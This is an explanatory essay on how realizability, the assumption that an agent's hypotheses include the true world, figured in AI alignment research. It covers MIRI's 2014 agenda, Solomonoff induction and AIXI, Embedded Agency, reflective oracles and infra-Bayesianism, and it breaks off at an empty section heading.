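# How the standing of realizability research in AI alignment changed from 2014 to 2024

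## What realizability means and how it entered MIRI's 2014 agenda

In learning theory, realizability is the assumption that an agent's hypotheses include the true environment, meaning the process that actually produces its observations, and that the agent gives this hypothesis a nonzero prior probability. Most proofs that a rational learner will find the truth depend on it. The assumption is harmless in many textbook problems, but it is much harder to defend when the agent is a physical part of the world it has to learn about, because the agent is smaller than that world and may not have room for a complete hypothesis about it.

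The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, took up this difficulty in its December 2014 research agenda. MIRI works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue goals that are good for people, and focuses mainly on systems more capable than any human. "Embedded Agency" (2018) later stated the difficulty prominently, infra-Bayesianism (2020) was proposed as a mathematical fix, and in 2024 MIRI parted with its Agent Foundations team. The problem's standing has three parts, which may not change together: the priority MIRI gave it over other work, the staff and money behind it, and the use that researchers elsewhere made of it.

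### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

A Bayesian agent starts with a hypothesis class (the set of possible worlds it considers) and a prior (the probability it gives each of them before seeing anything). Every hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible observation. When an observation arrives, the agent multiplies its probability for each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave the observation, then rescales the results so they sum to one. These new probabilities are the posterior. Hypotheses that predicted the observation well gain probability at the expense of the others. Because the agent only multiplies and rescales, a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero after any observation.

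Bayesian updating works very well if the true hypothesis is in the agent's class. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives a standard form of the guarantee. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the agent has a countable list of distinct hypotheses, and the true one has a prior above zero, then with probability one its posterior probability converges to 1. The paper's own bounds on the chance that an AI system's action causes harm also require the true hypothesis to have a prior above zero.

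Now take the truth out. An agent allows only two hypotheses about a coin: it lands heads one time in three, or two times in three. The agent gives each a probability of one half. The coin is in fact fair. A head is twice as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, so each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and each tail halves them:

posterior odds of 2/3 against 1/3 = 2^(heads − tails)

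The typical gap between heads and tails grows as the square root of the number of tosses. After 100 tosses it is about 10, which gives odds of 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. In roughly 37% of such runs, the agent ends up with odds of at least 1,000 to 1 for one of two false hypotheses. If it favours heads, it will pay up to 67 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar on heads but is worth only 50 cents.

More tosses don't make the posterior settle, because the gap between heads and tails is a random walk with no drift. It keeps crossing zero, and its swings get wider. After 10,000 tosses, odds of 10^30 to 1 are ordinary, and the favoured hypothesis will still change again. Bengio and colleagues prove that, for a fair coin and any pair of hypothesized biases p and 1 − p, the posterior probability of each hypothesis comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often.

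The agent keeps switching only because both hypotheses are equally far from the truth. If the coin landed heads 55% of the time, 2/3 would be closer, and the odds in its favour would double about every ten tosses. The agent would become certain of 2/3 and stay there. This is an instance of a theorem by Berk, restated in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), that when the truth is outside the class, the posterior concentrates on the best available approximations to it. Settling on a false hypothesis may be more worrying in practice than endless switching, because the agent's beliefs look exactly like those of an agent that has learned something true.

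Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that even without realizability, a Bayesian predictor never falls far behind any hypothesis in its class. On a logarithmic score, its total shortfall against a hypothesis is at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior, which is one bit for the coin. But each of the two hypotheses loses an average of about 0.085 bits per toss to a predictor that knows the coin is fair, and this loss accumulates without limit. The agent does about as well as the better of the two hypotheses, so it also falls further and further behind that predictor.

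Statisticians already knew this problem as misspecification. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), which appeared in the same month as MIRI's agenda, gives an example of a Bayesian who becomes strongly convinced of one of two equally bad distributions. A statistician who sees that the coin doesn't fit the model can add the missing hypothesis that the probability of heads is 1/2. MIRI's researchers asked what to do when the agent has no way of adding it.

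### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

One response is to make the class so large that it almost certainly contains the truth. Ray Solomonoff proposed this in 1964, and *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes the version MIRI's researchers worked from. An agent watches a sequence of bits and has to predict the next one. Its hypotheses are all possible computer programs, represented as Turing machines. A program n bits long gets a prior weight of 2^(−n), so a 10-bit program starts with about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one. At each step the agent discards every program whose output disagrees with what it has seen. The probability it then gives to a 1 is the share of the remaining weight held by programs that print a 1 next.

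Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these predictions converge to the true probabilities if the bits come from a computable distribution. This condition guarantees realizability, because the class contains every computable environment and therefore the true one. The predictor itself is not computable, since it would have to run every program, including those that never finish.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI (2000) extends Solomonoff induction to an agent that acts. Each turn, the agent takes an action and receives an observation that includes a reward. Its hypotheses are programs that take in the agent's actions and return observations and rewards. AIXI updates its beliefs about these programs as Solomonoff induction does, works out which course of action has the highest expected reward up to some horizon, takes the first step, and repeats.

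Realizability matters more for AIXI's choices than for Solomonoff prediction. A predictor with Solomonoff's prior keeps its relative guarantee against every computable predictor even if the world is not computable, but the known results on how well AIXI acts all assume realizability, as Demski and Garrabrant observe. AIXI is also uncomputable, and every hypothesis in its class is easier to compute than AIXI itself, so a world that contains AIXI is not one of the worlds it considers. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that once the agent treats its own actions as part of the history it has to explain, a process outside the hypothesis class is generating that history. They call this situation "unrealizable".

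### What the agenda asked for

MIRI released its agenda on 23 December 2014. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, set out six research topics. Four concerned the design of highly reliable agents:

- realistic world models
- decision theory, or what makes an action the best one available
- logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows, caused by limited computation
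- Vingean reflection, or how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself

The other two were corrigibility, meaning a system's willingness to accept correction, and value learning.

Realistic world models came first in the text, but Soares and Fallenstein did not rank the six topics. They did say that reliable agent design offered the most questions on which people could make progress at once. They also chose topics partly for being "uncrowded", so little use by researchers elsewhere helped qualify a topic for the agenda. By the first measure of standing, the realizability problem began as part of one topic among six, near the front of the agenda.

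Under that heading, Soares and Fallenstein wanted a precise measure of how well an agent would do in the real world. Such a measure needs a set of possible realities, a probability distribution over the set, and a rule for scoring the agent in each. Solomonoff had supplied all three, but for an agent that sits outside its environment and receives bits from it. Soares and Fallenstein used the name "naturalized induction" for the same exercise when the environment contains the agent and computes it. They presented three questions as open problems, with no answers: which environments contain a given algorithm, what a preference for simple hypotheses would look like over that narrower set, and how to score the agent.

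A second problem was ontology identification. Suppose an agent's goal is to make diamond, defined as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms, and its best model of the world is a large program. Somebody has to identify which parts of the program represent carbon atoms, and the answer may be messy if the program models the world using quantum mechanics and doesn't treat atoms as basic objects.

The agenda never uses the word "realizability", but the idea appears in more than one place. In the section on logical uncertainty, Soares and Fallenstein asked for a prior that puts non-zero probability on the complete extensions of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. This is the same demand, applied to mathematical theories instead of physical worlds. They reported that Hutter and others had defined a desirable prior of this kind and that Will Sawin and Abram Demski had then shown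 that no computation can approximate it. They also wrote that an agent reasoning about a world that computes it is always reasoning under logical uncertainty, so a theory of logical uncertainty seemed necessary for understanding how such an agent should reason.

Soares and Fallenstein justified starting this work before there was a system to study by pointing to the limits of testing. They cited an evolutionary search that was meant to build an oscillator but instead turned circuit-board tracks into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation with only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced this result. For a system smarter than its designers, they wanted not just tests but also an exact description of the problem it is meant to solve and an explanation of why it solves that problem. The explanation had to wait for real systems, but work on the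 description could start at once.

Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. Nobody can run that search in full, but it defines what programmers' shortcuts are approximating, and Soares and Fallenstein thought it would be very hard to trust a shortcut without knowing that. They conceded that practice has often come before theory, but wrote that where mistakes can kill people, it is "crucial that the theory come first".

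The chess analogy shows why an impractical ideal can be useful, but it gives less reason to think anyone can find one. Shannon started with the rules of chess and a definition of checkmate, whereas Soares and Fallenstein wrote that nobody could yet state the problem an embedded agent faces. They accepted that their work might prove irrelevant, but argued that starting it was still wiser than attempting all the theory at the last minute.

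In July 2016, MIRI updated *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the notice that had announced the agenda, to give its new title, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI renamed the agenda to distinguish it from a second one, on advanced machine learning systems, that it was going to pursue in parallel. The label "agent foundations" comes from this title and refers to mathematical and conceptual research on what ideal reasoning and decision-making are for an agent inside the physical world. In the retitled version, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) required only that "certain theoretical insights" come first, rather than "the theory". The word "realizability" is absent from this version as well. By mid-2016, the problem belonged to one of two research programmes at MIRI instead of its only one.

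### Why a smaller Solomonoff inductor does not help

The fullest early argument is in Soares's 2015 report, one of six papers that supported the agenda. Soares begins by saying that the set of environments "must contain reality" if the theory is to describe learning about the real world. This requirement is realizability. He doubts that the set of all Turing machines is a safe choice. Physics now looks computable to any finite precision, but it once looked Newtonian, and an agent that is supposed to surpass its programmers' science shouldn't assume their physics is correct.

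He then asks whether one could adapt Solomonoff's method for a reasoner inside the world. As it stands, the method has to be larger than the environment, because it holds a distribution over all programs and assumes that one of them is the real environment. A reasoner that is part of the world can't hold such a distribution.

The natural way to make the method computable is to restrict the agent to programs shorter than some length l that run for at most t steps between one observation and the next. But the agent has to run these programs to make a prediction, so it uses more than t steps per turn itself. The world includes the agent, so computing the world also takes more than t steps per turn. Every hypothesis in the class takes at most t steps, so the real world is not in the class, and the agent gives probability zero to its own existence.

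Raising the limit t does not close the gap, because the agent's running time always exceeds the limit on its hypotheses. With l at 20 bits, there are up to a million programs. If t is 1,000 steps, the agent may need a billion steps per turn, and if t is a billion, it may need 10^15.

Soares concludes that an embedded agent has to reason about environments it cannot compute. This leads back to logical uncertainty, for which he says no satisfactory theory yet existed. His argument rules out only agents that learn by running each hypothesis in full. An agent could still hold a short, correct description of the laws of physics without being able to work out most of what follows from it, as Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge. The argument also doesn't establish how badly an agent would predict if its class lacked the true world. The class might contain an approximation good enough to predict well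 for any practical purpose, or the agent might behave like the one with the coin.

Another of Soares's examples, the Heating Up game, shows a problem besides size. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one, for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take all ten, for a reward of 10. Cracking the box requires a very long computation, and the box has a thermometer. If the agent gives off too much heat while thinking, the box destroys the prizes and the reward is 0. An environment in AIXI's class receives only the agent's actions, so two agents that choose the same action get the same reward, however much computation each one used. No program in the class can therefore represent the game, and giving AIXI more computing power would not add one that could.

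## The case for understanding embedded agents first

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, both then at MIRI, made realizability a named problem in "Embedded Agency", a series of illustrated posts from late 2018. *Embedded World-Models*, the part about learning, came out on 2 November. The first problem it listed was that the real world isn't in the agent's hypothesis class.

Demski and Garrabrant introduce embedded agency with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, with no clear boundary between them. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei, and Demski and Garrabrant wanted an equally good theory of Emmy. They split the work into four problems: what it means for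 Emmy to choose an action, how she can model a world bigger than herself, how she can trust a smarter successor, and how she can keep her own parts from working against her. Realizability falls under the second problem.

They objected that AIXI gets its results by being much larger than its environment, which lets it update over a class of hypotheses that contains the truth. They didn't mind that nobody can run AIXI, since a theoretical model can explain something that also happens in programs people do run. AIXI may help researchers understand an agent whose hypothesis class is nearly good enough, but Emmy, the embedded agent, also has to solve problems that are "different in kind". Soares called this sort of preliminary work "deconfusion". *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* (adamShimi, 2020) quotes his description of it as reaching the point where one can think about a topic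 without "continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

### What a Bayesian keeps and loses

The relative guarantee that the coin agent enjoyed holds for every Bayesian predictor, and the proof takes two lines. Write π(h) for the prior probability of a hypothesis h, and h(e) for the probability that h gives to a whole history of observations e. The agent's own probability for e is the average over all its hypotheses, weighted by the prior, so it is at least as large as the contribution from h alone:

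P(e) ≥ π(h) · h(e)

Taking logarithms and reversing the signs gives

−log P(e) ≤ −log h(e) + log(1/π(h))

The left side is the agent's total log loss, and the first term on the right is the total log loss of h. If h had a prior of 1/1024, the agent loses at most 10 bits more than h, however long the history is. The proof doesn't refer to the true environment, so the bound holds whether or not the agent's class contains it. With Solomonoff's prior, the agent's total log loss is never more than 1,000 bits above that of a weather model that takes 1,000 bits to write down.

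Demski and Garrabrant suggest thinking of each hypothesis as an expert and its probability as how much the agent trusts that expert. Whenever an expert predicts a little better than the agent, the agent trusts that expert more, and it would be copying the expert exactly before it fell behind by more than the limit.

The bound is weaker than it looks because the agent can lose all 10 bits on a single prediction. It may give a probability of 1/1024 to an event that is nearly certain under h. If that event is the collapse of a bridge, the agent's good record on everything else won't help much.

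Demski and Garrabrant list five things that can go wrong for an agent that needs more than low relative loss. One is that its posterior can oscillate forever, as it does with the fair coin. Another is that its probabilities can be badly calibrated. The agent in the coin example may assign heads a 67% probability through thousands of tosses, even though heads comes up about half the time.

The agent's estimates of a mean can also be arbitrarily wrong. Suppose a lottery ticket wins once in a million draws, and each draw also comes with a toss of a fair coin. The agent has two hypotheses. The first has the correct odds for the coin but has the ticket winning once in 100,000 draws. The second has the correct odds for the ticket but has the coin landing heads 60% of the time. The coin provides far more evidence per draw than the ticket, so the agent settles on the first hypothesis and values the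 ticket at ten times its worth. Log loss doesn't depend on the size of the prize, so a bigger prize increases the error without giving the agent any more evidence against the first hypothesis.

The last two failures concern things the agent never observes directly. If a thermometer reads two degrees high, a doctor whose hypotheses all assume it is accurate will diagnose fevers in healthy patients, yet still predict the next reading very well. An agent whose hypotheses all leave out air pressure may conclude that a falling barometer needle causes storms. It will still forecast storms well, but it may try to prevent one by holding the needle still.

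False beliefs are a bigger problem for an agent that acts than for one that only predicts, because low prediction loss doesn't guarantee good choices. The agent incurs prediction loss only on the observations it receives, so if a false belief stops it from ever trying an action, it never gets the evidence that would correct the belief.

Demski and Garrabrant cite two results on how well AIXI acts, and refer to Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), for the details. The first is that AIXI gets the highest possible expected reward if the environment is drawn at random from Solomonoff's distribution, but this is nearly true by definition. The second is for a version of AIXI that uses Thompson sampling, which means it picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. This agent's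 performance approaches the optimum in any environment that behaves like a Turing machine with access to random bits. Both proofs need the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses, and Demski and Garrabrant write that they "don't know" whether AIXI does well when it isn't.

### The grain of truth in games

Assuming realizability for a single learner may be wrong but creates no contradiction, whereas it can create one when the environment contains other learners. Game theorists call the assumption a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives some prior probability to the way the others actually behave.

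Suppose Ann and Bob are playing rock-paper-scissors, and each can predict the other better than chance. If Ann predicts that Bob will play rock, she plays paper. But if Bob predicts that, he plays scissors instead, and Ann's prediction is wrong. Game theory deals with this through the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Here, that means both players choose each move with probability 1/3. But this assumes the players already have a correct description of each other, and Demski and Garrabrant wanted to know how players could learn one.

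Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game will end up playing close to a Nash equilibrium if they have a grain of truth. It is hard to find a class of strategies that gives them one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing strategies doesn't work. If player 2's class lacks player 1's best strategy, player 2 can add it. But this changes player 2's beliefs and so perhaps player 2's own best strategy, which may now be missing from player 1's class. The players need a class that already contains the best responses to beliefs about the strategies in it.

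Small classes of this kind exist. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each strategy in the class cooperates until some fixed round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about the opponent's fixed round, some strategy in the class is a best reply. This works only because both players know which game they are playing. The class of all strategies, by contrast, is too large for any useful prior to cover. The class of all computer programs fails because the best response to a mixture of every program is not itself a program, which is also why AIXI isn't in its own class.

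MIRI's researchers got round this with an idealised device called a reflective oracle. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) proved that such oracles exist. A program can ask the oracle whether some program M prints 1 with probability greater than p. M may also use the oracle, and may even be the program asking. If M always finishes, the oracle answers yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

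Letting the oracle randomise prevents the contradiction. Take a program that asks the oracle whether its own chance of printing 1 is greater than one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never print 1, so the answer would be false. If it always answered no, the program would always print 1, and that answer would be false too. So the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability. The program then prints 1 exactly half the time, the only case where the rules allow a random answer. Ann and Bob can ask about each other in the same way, and their predictions stay consistent.

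*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) applied this to the class of all strategies that a program with the oracle can compute. The class includes every ordinary computable strategy, as well as the Bayesian players trying to learn about it. Demski and Garrabrant called reflective oracles a "very general solution", which was slightly premature. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, write that the 2016 paper relied on Thompson sampling and so did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem, which is about ordinary Bayesian players. Wyeth and colleagues supply the missing proof for known repeated games, and show that in unknown games, players using Thompson sampling converge to an approximate equilibrium.

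They also prove that their strategies are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce better and better approximations to such a strategy but can never determine how close it has come. Many people would have expected less of an oracle, but this is still no use to an agent with a deadline. Demski and Garrabrant had already identified the main limitation, which is that reflective oracles require agents that have unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs. The players fit into each other's worlds because they all have infinite computing time, so the result doesn't help Soares's reasoner, which has a limited number of steps per turn.

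### Uncertainty about consequences

An agent with limited computation faces non-realizability even when it reasons only about pure mathematics. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable probability distribution can be fully consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, so a computable prior over mathematical claims contains no correct hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant write that if an agent with such a prior simply updates on each theorem it proves, its beliefs swing wildly instead of settling on reasonable estimates.

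The usual test of good probabilities is that nobody can make a Dutch book against them, which is a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together guarantee it a loss. To pass, an agent has to know everything that follows from its beliefs. If it gives different probabilities to two statements that a bettor has proved equivalent, the bettor can buy a bet on the one the agent thinks is less likely, sell it a bet on the other, and keep the difference. Garrabrant's logical induction, from 2016, weakens the test by counting only bets that somebody could work out quickly, so an agent can miss a very deep consequence of its beliefs and still pass. Demski and Garrabrant present it as "an early attempt" at a version of Solomonoff induction that covers mathematical uncertainty.

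Dutch books are also the standard argument that a Bayesian's plans stay consistent over time, so that its actions on Monday don't defeat its actions on Tuesday. Emmy can't update as a full Bayesian, so the argument doesn't apply to her. Demski and Garrabrant warn that agents like her tend to "get into wars with their future selves". This is probably the strongest reason to count realizability as an alignment problem. People who build a learning system want it to keep its goals as it learns, but the best available theory of how it could do so assumes a kind of updating that no physical system can carry out.

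### Objections to the argument

MIRI introduces the size problem by arguing that a detailed model of the world would have to include a detailed model of the agent, and that an agent "can't fit inside its own head". The programmer Vladimir Nesov objected in November 2020, in comments on adamShimi's post. Programs called quines print their own complete source code, so a part can contain a full description of itself. A part also doesn't need a shorter description than the whole. A billion-bit world has far more possible arrangements than an agent with a million bits of memory has memory states, so the agent can't have a separate state for each arrangement. But if a 1,000-bit program generates that world, agent included, the agent can store the program. Nesov concluded that being inside the world doesn't make non-realizability inevitable. He granted that the words "in every detail" matter in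 MIRI's version.

Nesov is right that the argument from storage fails, but Soares's argument from running time remains. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the creators of infra-Bayesianism, made the same point in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP when she said that the agent is "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space".

Soares's argument still leaves open the case where Emmy knows the true physics but can't work out most of its consequences. Demski and Garrabrant accept that this case is realistic, but answer that Bayesian updating requires an agent to know what follows from what it knows. Every hypothesis has to give a definite probability to each observation, or the agent can't tell how much the observation should change its confidence in the hypothesis. If Emmy can't calculate what her physics implies about tomorrow's weather, she can't use that weather to test her physics.

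This is a good answer, but it changes the problem. The true hypothesis may be in Emmy's class after all, but she lacks a theory for judging hypotheses she can evaluate only roughly. "Embedded Agency" also doesn't show that rough evaluation goes badly in practice. Engineers predict how bridges and orbits will behave using physics they can't solve exactly. Demski and Garrabrant establish that the existing theorems don't cover such reasoning, but not how often it fails.

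A reader commenting on the forum version of *Embedded World-Models* went further and doubted that a theory of ideal reasoning could ever guide an embedded agent. The reader argued that following such a theory means searching a whole set of practical strategies for the best one. Solomonoff induction searches the computable predictors, but the search isn't computable. Logical induction competes with fast algorithms by running more slowly than they do. Any agent that somebody builds is one of the strategies in the set, so being told to search the set doesn't help anyone build it. The reader compared this to a strong chess player, who may make the same moves as someone who consults every player in the world but isn't approximating that procedure.

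Another commenter replied that a shortened version of the full chess search, which looks a few moves deep and then estimates who is ahead, makes a decent chess program. The first reader answered that many series converge to π, and knowing the limit doesn't tell you which is accurate after ten terms. Shannon's ideal helped programmers because a shallow version of it happened to work well. Soares and Fallenstein's chess analogy therefore depends on an ideal embedded agent also having a useful shallow version, which nobody has shown.

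### Later work outside MIRI

Researchers outside MIRI published at least four formal papers on these problems in 2025, including the one by Wyeth and colleagues on games. Hutter, AIXI's inventor, is an author of three, so the interest may be narrower than it appears.

Researchers had usually assumed that AIXI fails as an embedded agent, and Wyeth and Hutter tried to prove it. They study "joint AIXI", which uses one Solomonoff-style distribution to predict both its observations and its own actions. They test it in one of the simplest possible environments, where each reward copies the bit the agent just output. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns this rule, and the probability it assigns to a run of correct rewards falls towards zero as the run gets longer. The original AIXI's prior keeps that probability above a fixed positive number. The log-loss bound doesn't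 prevent joint AIXI's failure because it covers the whole history, including actions that no hypothesis in the class predicts well.

The failure is less serious than it sounds, because Wyeth and Hutter chose the actions adversarially and don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence. They also show that a small repair lets the agent learn every deterministic computable environment, even with adversarial actions. Solomonoff's distribution leaves some probability unassigned, because some programs stop printing, and the repair is to rescale the agent's probabilities to sum to one. Whether this also works in environments with randomness is an open question. Wyeth and Hutter draw directly on MIRI's work and call the version of AIXI that MIRI's researchers built with reflective oracles "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)", while noting that it still needs unbounded computation.

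Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent to what worked in the past, which is a poor guide when the agents around it are learning too. In a November 2025 paper, Meulemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, propose "prospective learning", in which an agent adjusts to the future it predicts. Each agent has hypotheses about whole universes that include itself, so it predicts its own actions along with everything else. If the agents have a grain of truth, their predictions converge to the truth even though all of them are changing, and their behaviour approaches a new kind of equilibrium, in which each agent responds as well as it can given its beliefs about itself and the others. An agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own copy can treat its choice as evidence about what the copy will do, and cooperate.

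Meulemans and colleagues secure the grain of truth by constructing a predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. They prove that it exists and offer it as an alternative to reflective oracles. They cite Demski and Garrabrant for the idea of embedded agency and call reflective oracles a "landmark" construction. Like the oracles, their predictor makes the hypothesis class rich enough to include the truth, so it isn't a method for learning when the class excludes the truth.

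In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, a 2025 paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues accept that the agent is too small. The big world hypothesis, which comes from reinforcement learning, holds that an agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution and should therefore keep adjusting an approximate one. Researchers usually study this by giving the agent an artificial limit, such as a small memory. Lewandowski and colleagues instead place the agent inside an environment that can simulate any computation, like Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple local rules. The agent is a finite region of that environment, so however large it is, its capacity is finite and there are always patterns of behaviour it can't produce.

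They then define a goal called interactivity. An agent scores highly if its future behaviour is complex but becomes much easier to predict from its past behaviour. They prove that an agent with this goal can always benefit from more capacity, and that if it ever stops learning, it does worse than it could have. The second result depends on the goal, because the score rewards continual change. An agent whose only goal was to keep a room at 20 degrees might still do well after it stopped learning.

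The paper by Lewandowski and colleagues is also the only one of the four to train neural networks. Deep linear networks sustained their interactivity and did better as they got deeper, while networks with ReLU units, a standard nonlinear component, collapsed. The agents observed only their own actions, so the test measured whether a network could keep adapting, not how it would cope with an outside world too large for it to model. The paper cites "Embedded Agency" once, as motivation, and takes its mathematics from reinforcement learning and algorithmic complexity theory.

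## The case for rebuilding learning theory: Kosoy and infra-Bayesianism

Reflective oracles and the predictor of Meulemans and colleagues both restore realizability by enlarging the hypothesis class until it contains the truth. Vanessa Kosoy instead accepts that an agent will never have a complete description of the world, and lets each of its hypotheses describe only a part. She wants a theorem about how well the agent will do if one of those partial descriptions is true, whatever the rest of the world is like.

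This is the idea behind infra-Bayesianism, which is part of a larger programme that Kosoy calls the learning-theoretic agenda. *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) argues that to find the programme worthwhile, someone has to believe that experiments alone can't show that a powerful AI is safe, since some failures would leave no chance to try again. They also have to believe that mathematics must provide the missing assurance, and that the best candidate is a theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts. adamShimi thought that nearly everyone in the field accepted the point about experiments, but that many doubted whether useful theorems of this kind exist.

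### Why Kosoy expects no complete hypothesis

In the 2021 AXRP interview, Kosoy restated Soares's argument about running time as a claim that Bayesian agents hold a false belief. She told the host, Daniel Filan, that these agents have a "dogmatic belief" that the world is as easy to compute as their hypotheses. They assign this belief probability one, so no evidence can correct it.

A reader of Gelb (2025), *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, asked whether an agent has to compute a hypothesis to learn it. Suppose a learner has to identify a hidden function, which is one of two possibilities. Given a network of dots and lines, one function returns the size of the largest group of dots that all have lines to each other, and the other returns the size of the largest group with no lines between them. Both are very hard to compute for a big network. But the learner can ask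 for the function's value on a network of 100 dots with a line between every pair. The first function returns 100 and the second returns 1, so the learner can identify the function with one question.

A reply under the article granted this but called such cases contrived. Avoiding non-realizability would require a hypothesis class that people can write down without already knowing everything, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe. The reply found this so implausible that it called non-realizability "unavoidable". That is a judgement rather than a theorem, but it is hard to think of a realistic counterexample.

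### Hypotheses with gaps

Kosoy first worked on partial descriptions under the name "incomplete models". *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) gives a reason for wanting them. In one sequence, every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, yet Solomonoff's predictor never becomes reliably confident of the copies if its probabilities are not rescaled. Kosoy's main theorem on incomplete models, from 2017, constructs a forecaster whose predictions converge to any true partial rule of this kind in a suitable countable list.

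In 2020 Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, set out to collect Kosoy's posts into one short piece and found that the mathematics did not quite work for agents that act rather than only forecast. Five months later the two published a much longer series, which opens with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa, 2020). Appel wrote it up and credited Kosoy with almost all of the ideas and theorems.

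The basic object, the credal set, came from an existing field called imprecise probability. It is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, where "convex" means that it contains every mixture of its members. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduces it with the Ellsberg paradox. An urn holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportions, and a bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from it is red. People usually value this bet below the same bet on an urn with 50 balls of each colour, and they value a bet on black just as low. No single probability of red explains both low values, because if red is less than 50% likely, black is more than 50% likely. An agent can instead allow every probability of red from 40% to 60% and value each bet by its worst case. Both bets on the unknown urn are then worth $40, and both bets on the known one are worth $50.

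For an agent, the rule is to choose the policy that does best in its worst case:

value of a policy = minimum, over μ in C, of the expected utility under μ

In one example, a world produces an endless string of bits. Every even-numbered bit is 1, and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule the agent knows. The agent guesses each bit in advance, and its score is the share it gets right. The agent's hypothesis is the set C of all distributions in which the even-numbered bits are certain to be 1. C allows every possible pattern on the odd-numbered bits, including patterns that no computer could produce.

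If the agent guesses 1 every time, its worst case is a world with 0 in every odd position, and it scores 1/2. Any other fixed rule for the odd bits has the same problem, because C contains the world that does the opposite. But suppose the agent guesses 1 on the even bits and tosses a fair coin for each odd one. It gets all the even bits and, on average, half of the odd bits:

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4

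This holds for every world in C, as long as the bit doesn't depend on the agent's coin toss. No policy guarantees more, because C also contains the world whose odd bits are fair coin tosses, and no policy can do better than one half on those.

A Bayesian agent must also assign probabilities to the odd bits, and this can make its predictions of the even bits worse. Suppose it considers two hypotheses. Under A, the even bits are always 1 and each odd bit is 0 with probability 90%. Under B, every bit is a fair coin toss. If every bit turns out to be 1, each pair of bits has probability 0.1 under A and 0.25 under B, so after ten pairs the odds in favour of B have grown by a factor of about 9,500. An agent that began by giving A and B equal weight now gives the next even bit barely more than a 50% chance of being 1, although A predicted every even bit correctly. It would still guess 1, but it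 would refuse to pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the bit is 1.

Adding a hypothesis that predicts the even bits with certainty and treats the odd bits as random would repair that case. But the agent would then believe that the odd bits are random, and someone who knew more about them could exploit it. In Gelb's example, a Bayesian called Bob thinks yes and no are equally likely for each of two questions. A powerful predictor, Omega, chooses one of the questions and offers Bob a bet that pays $1.10 if he answers correctly and costs him $1 if he doesn't. Bob expects to gain 5 cents. But Omega picks a question Bob will get wrong unless he would get both right, which happens only one time in four, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. An infra-Bayesian agent leaves open how Omega chooses, finds that every way of betting loses money in the worst case, and declines.

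An agent normally has many credal sets as hypotheses, with an ordinary prior over them. One might fix the even bits, another might fix the odd ones, and a third might require every bit to differ from the one before. If hypothesis C_i has prior weight w_i, then

value of a policy = Σ w_i × (minimum, over μ in C_i, of the expected utility under μ)

Kosoy told Filan that if the real world lies inside one of the sets, the agent will "learn this fact and exploit it". This guarantee doesn't hold if the real world is outside every set, so infra-Bayesianism still needs a form of realizability. But the requirement is far weaker, and a small agent might be able to meet it, because the agent only needs a hypothesis that is true of the world, not one that matches it exactly.

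### Keeping to a plan

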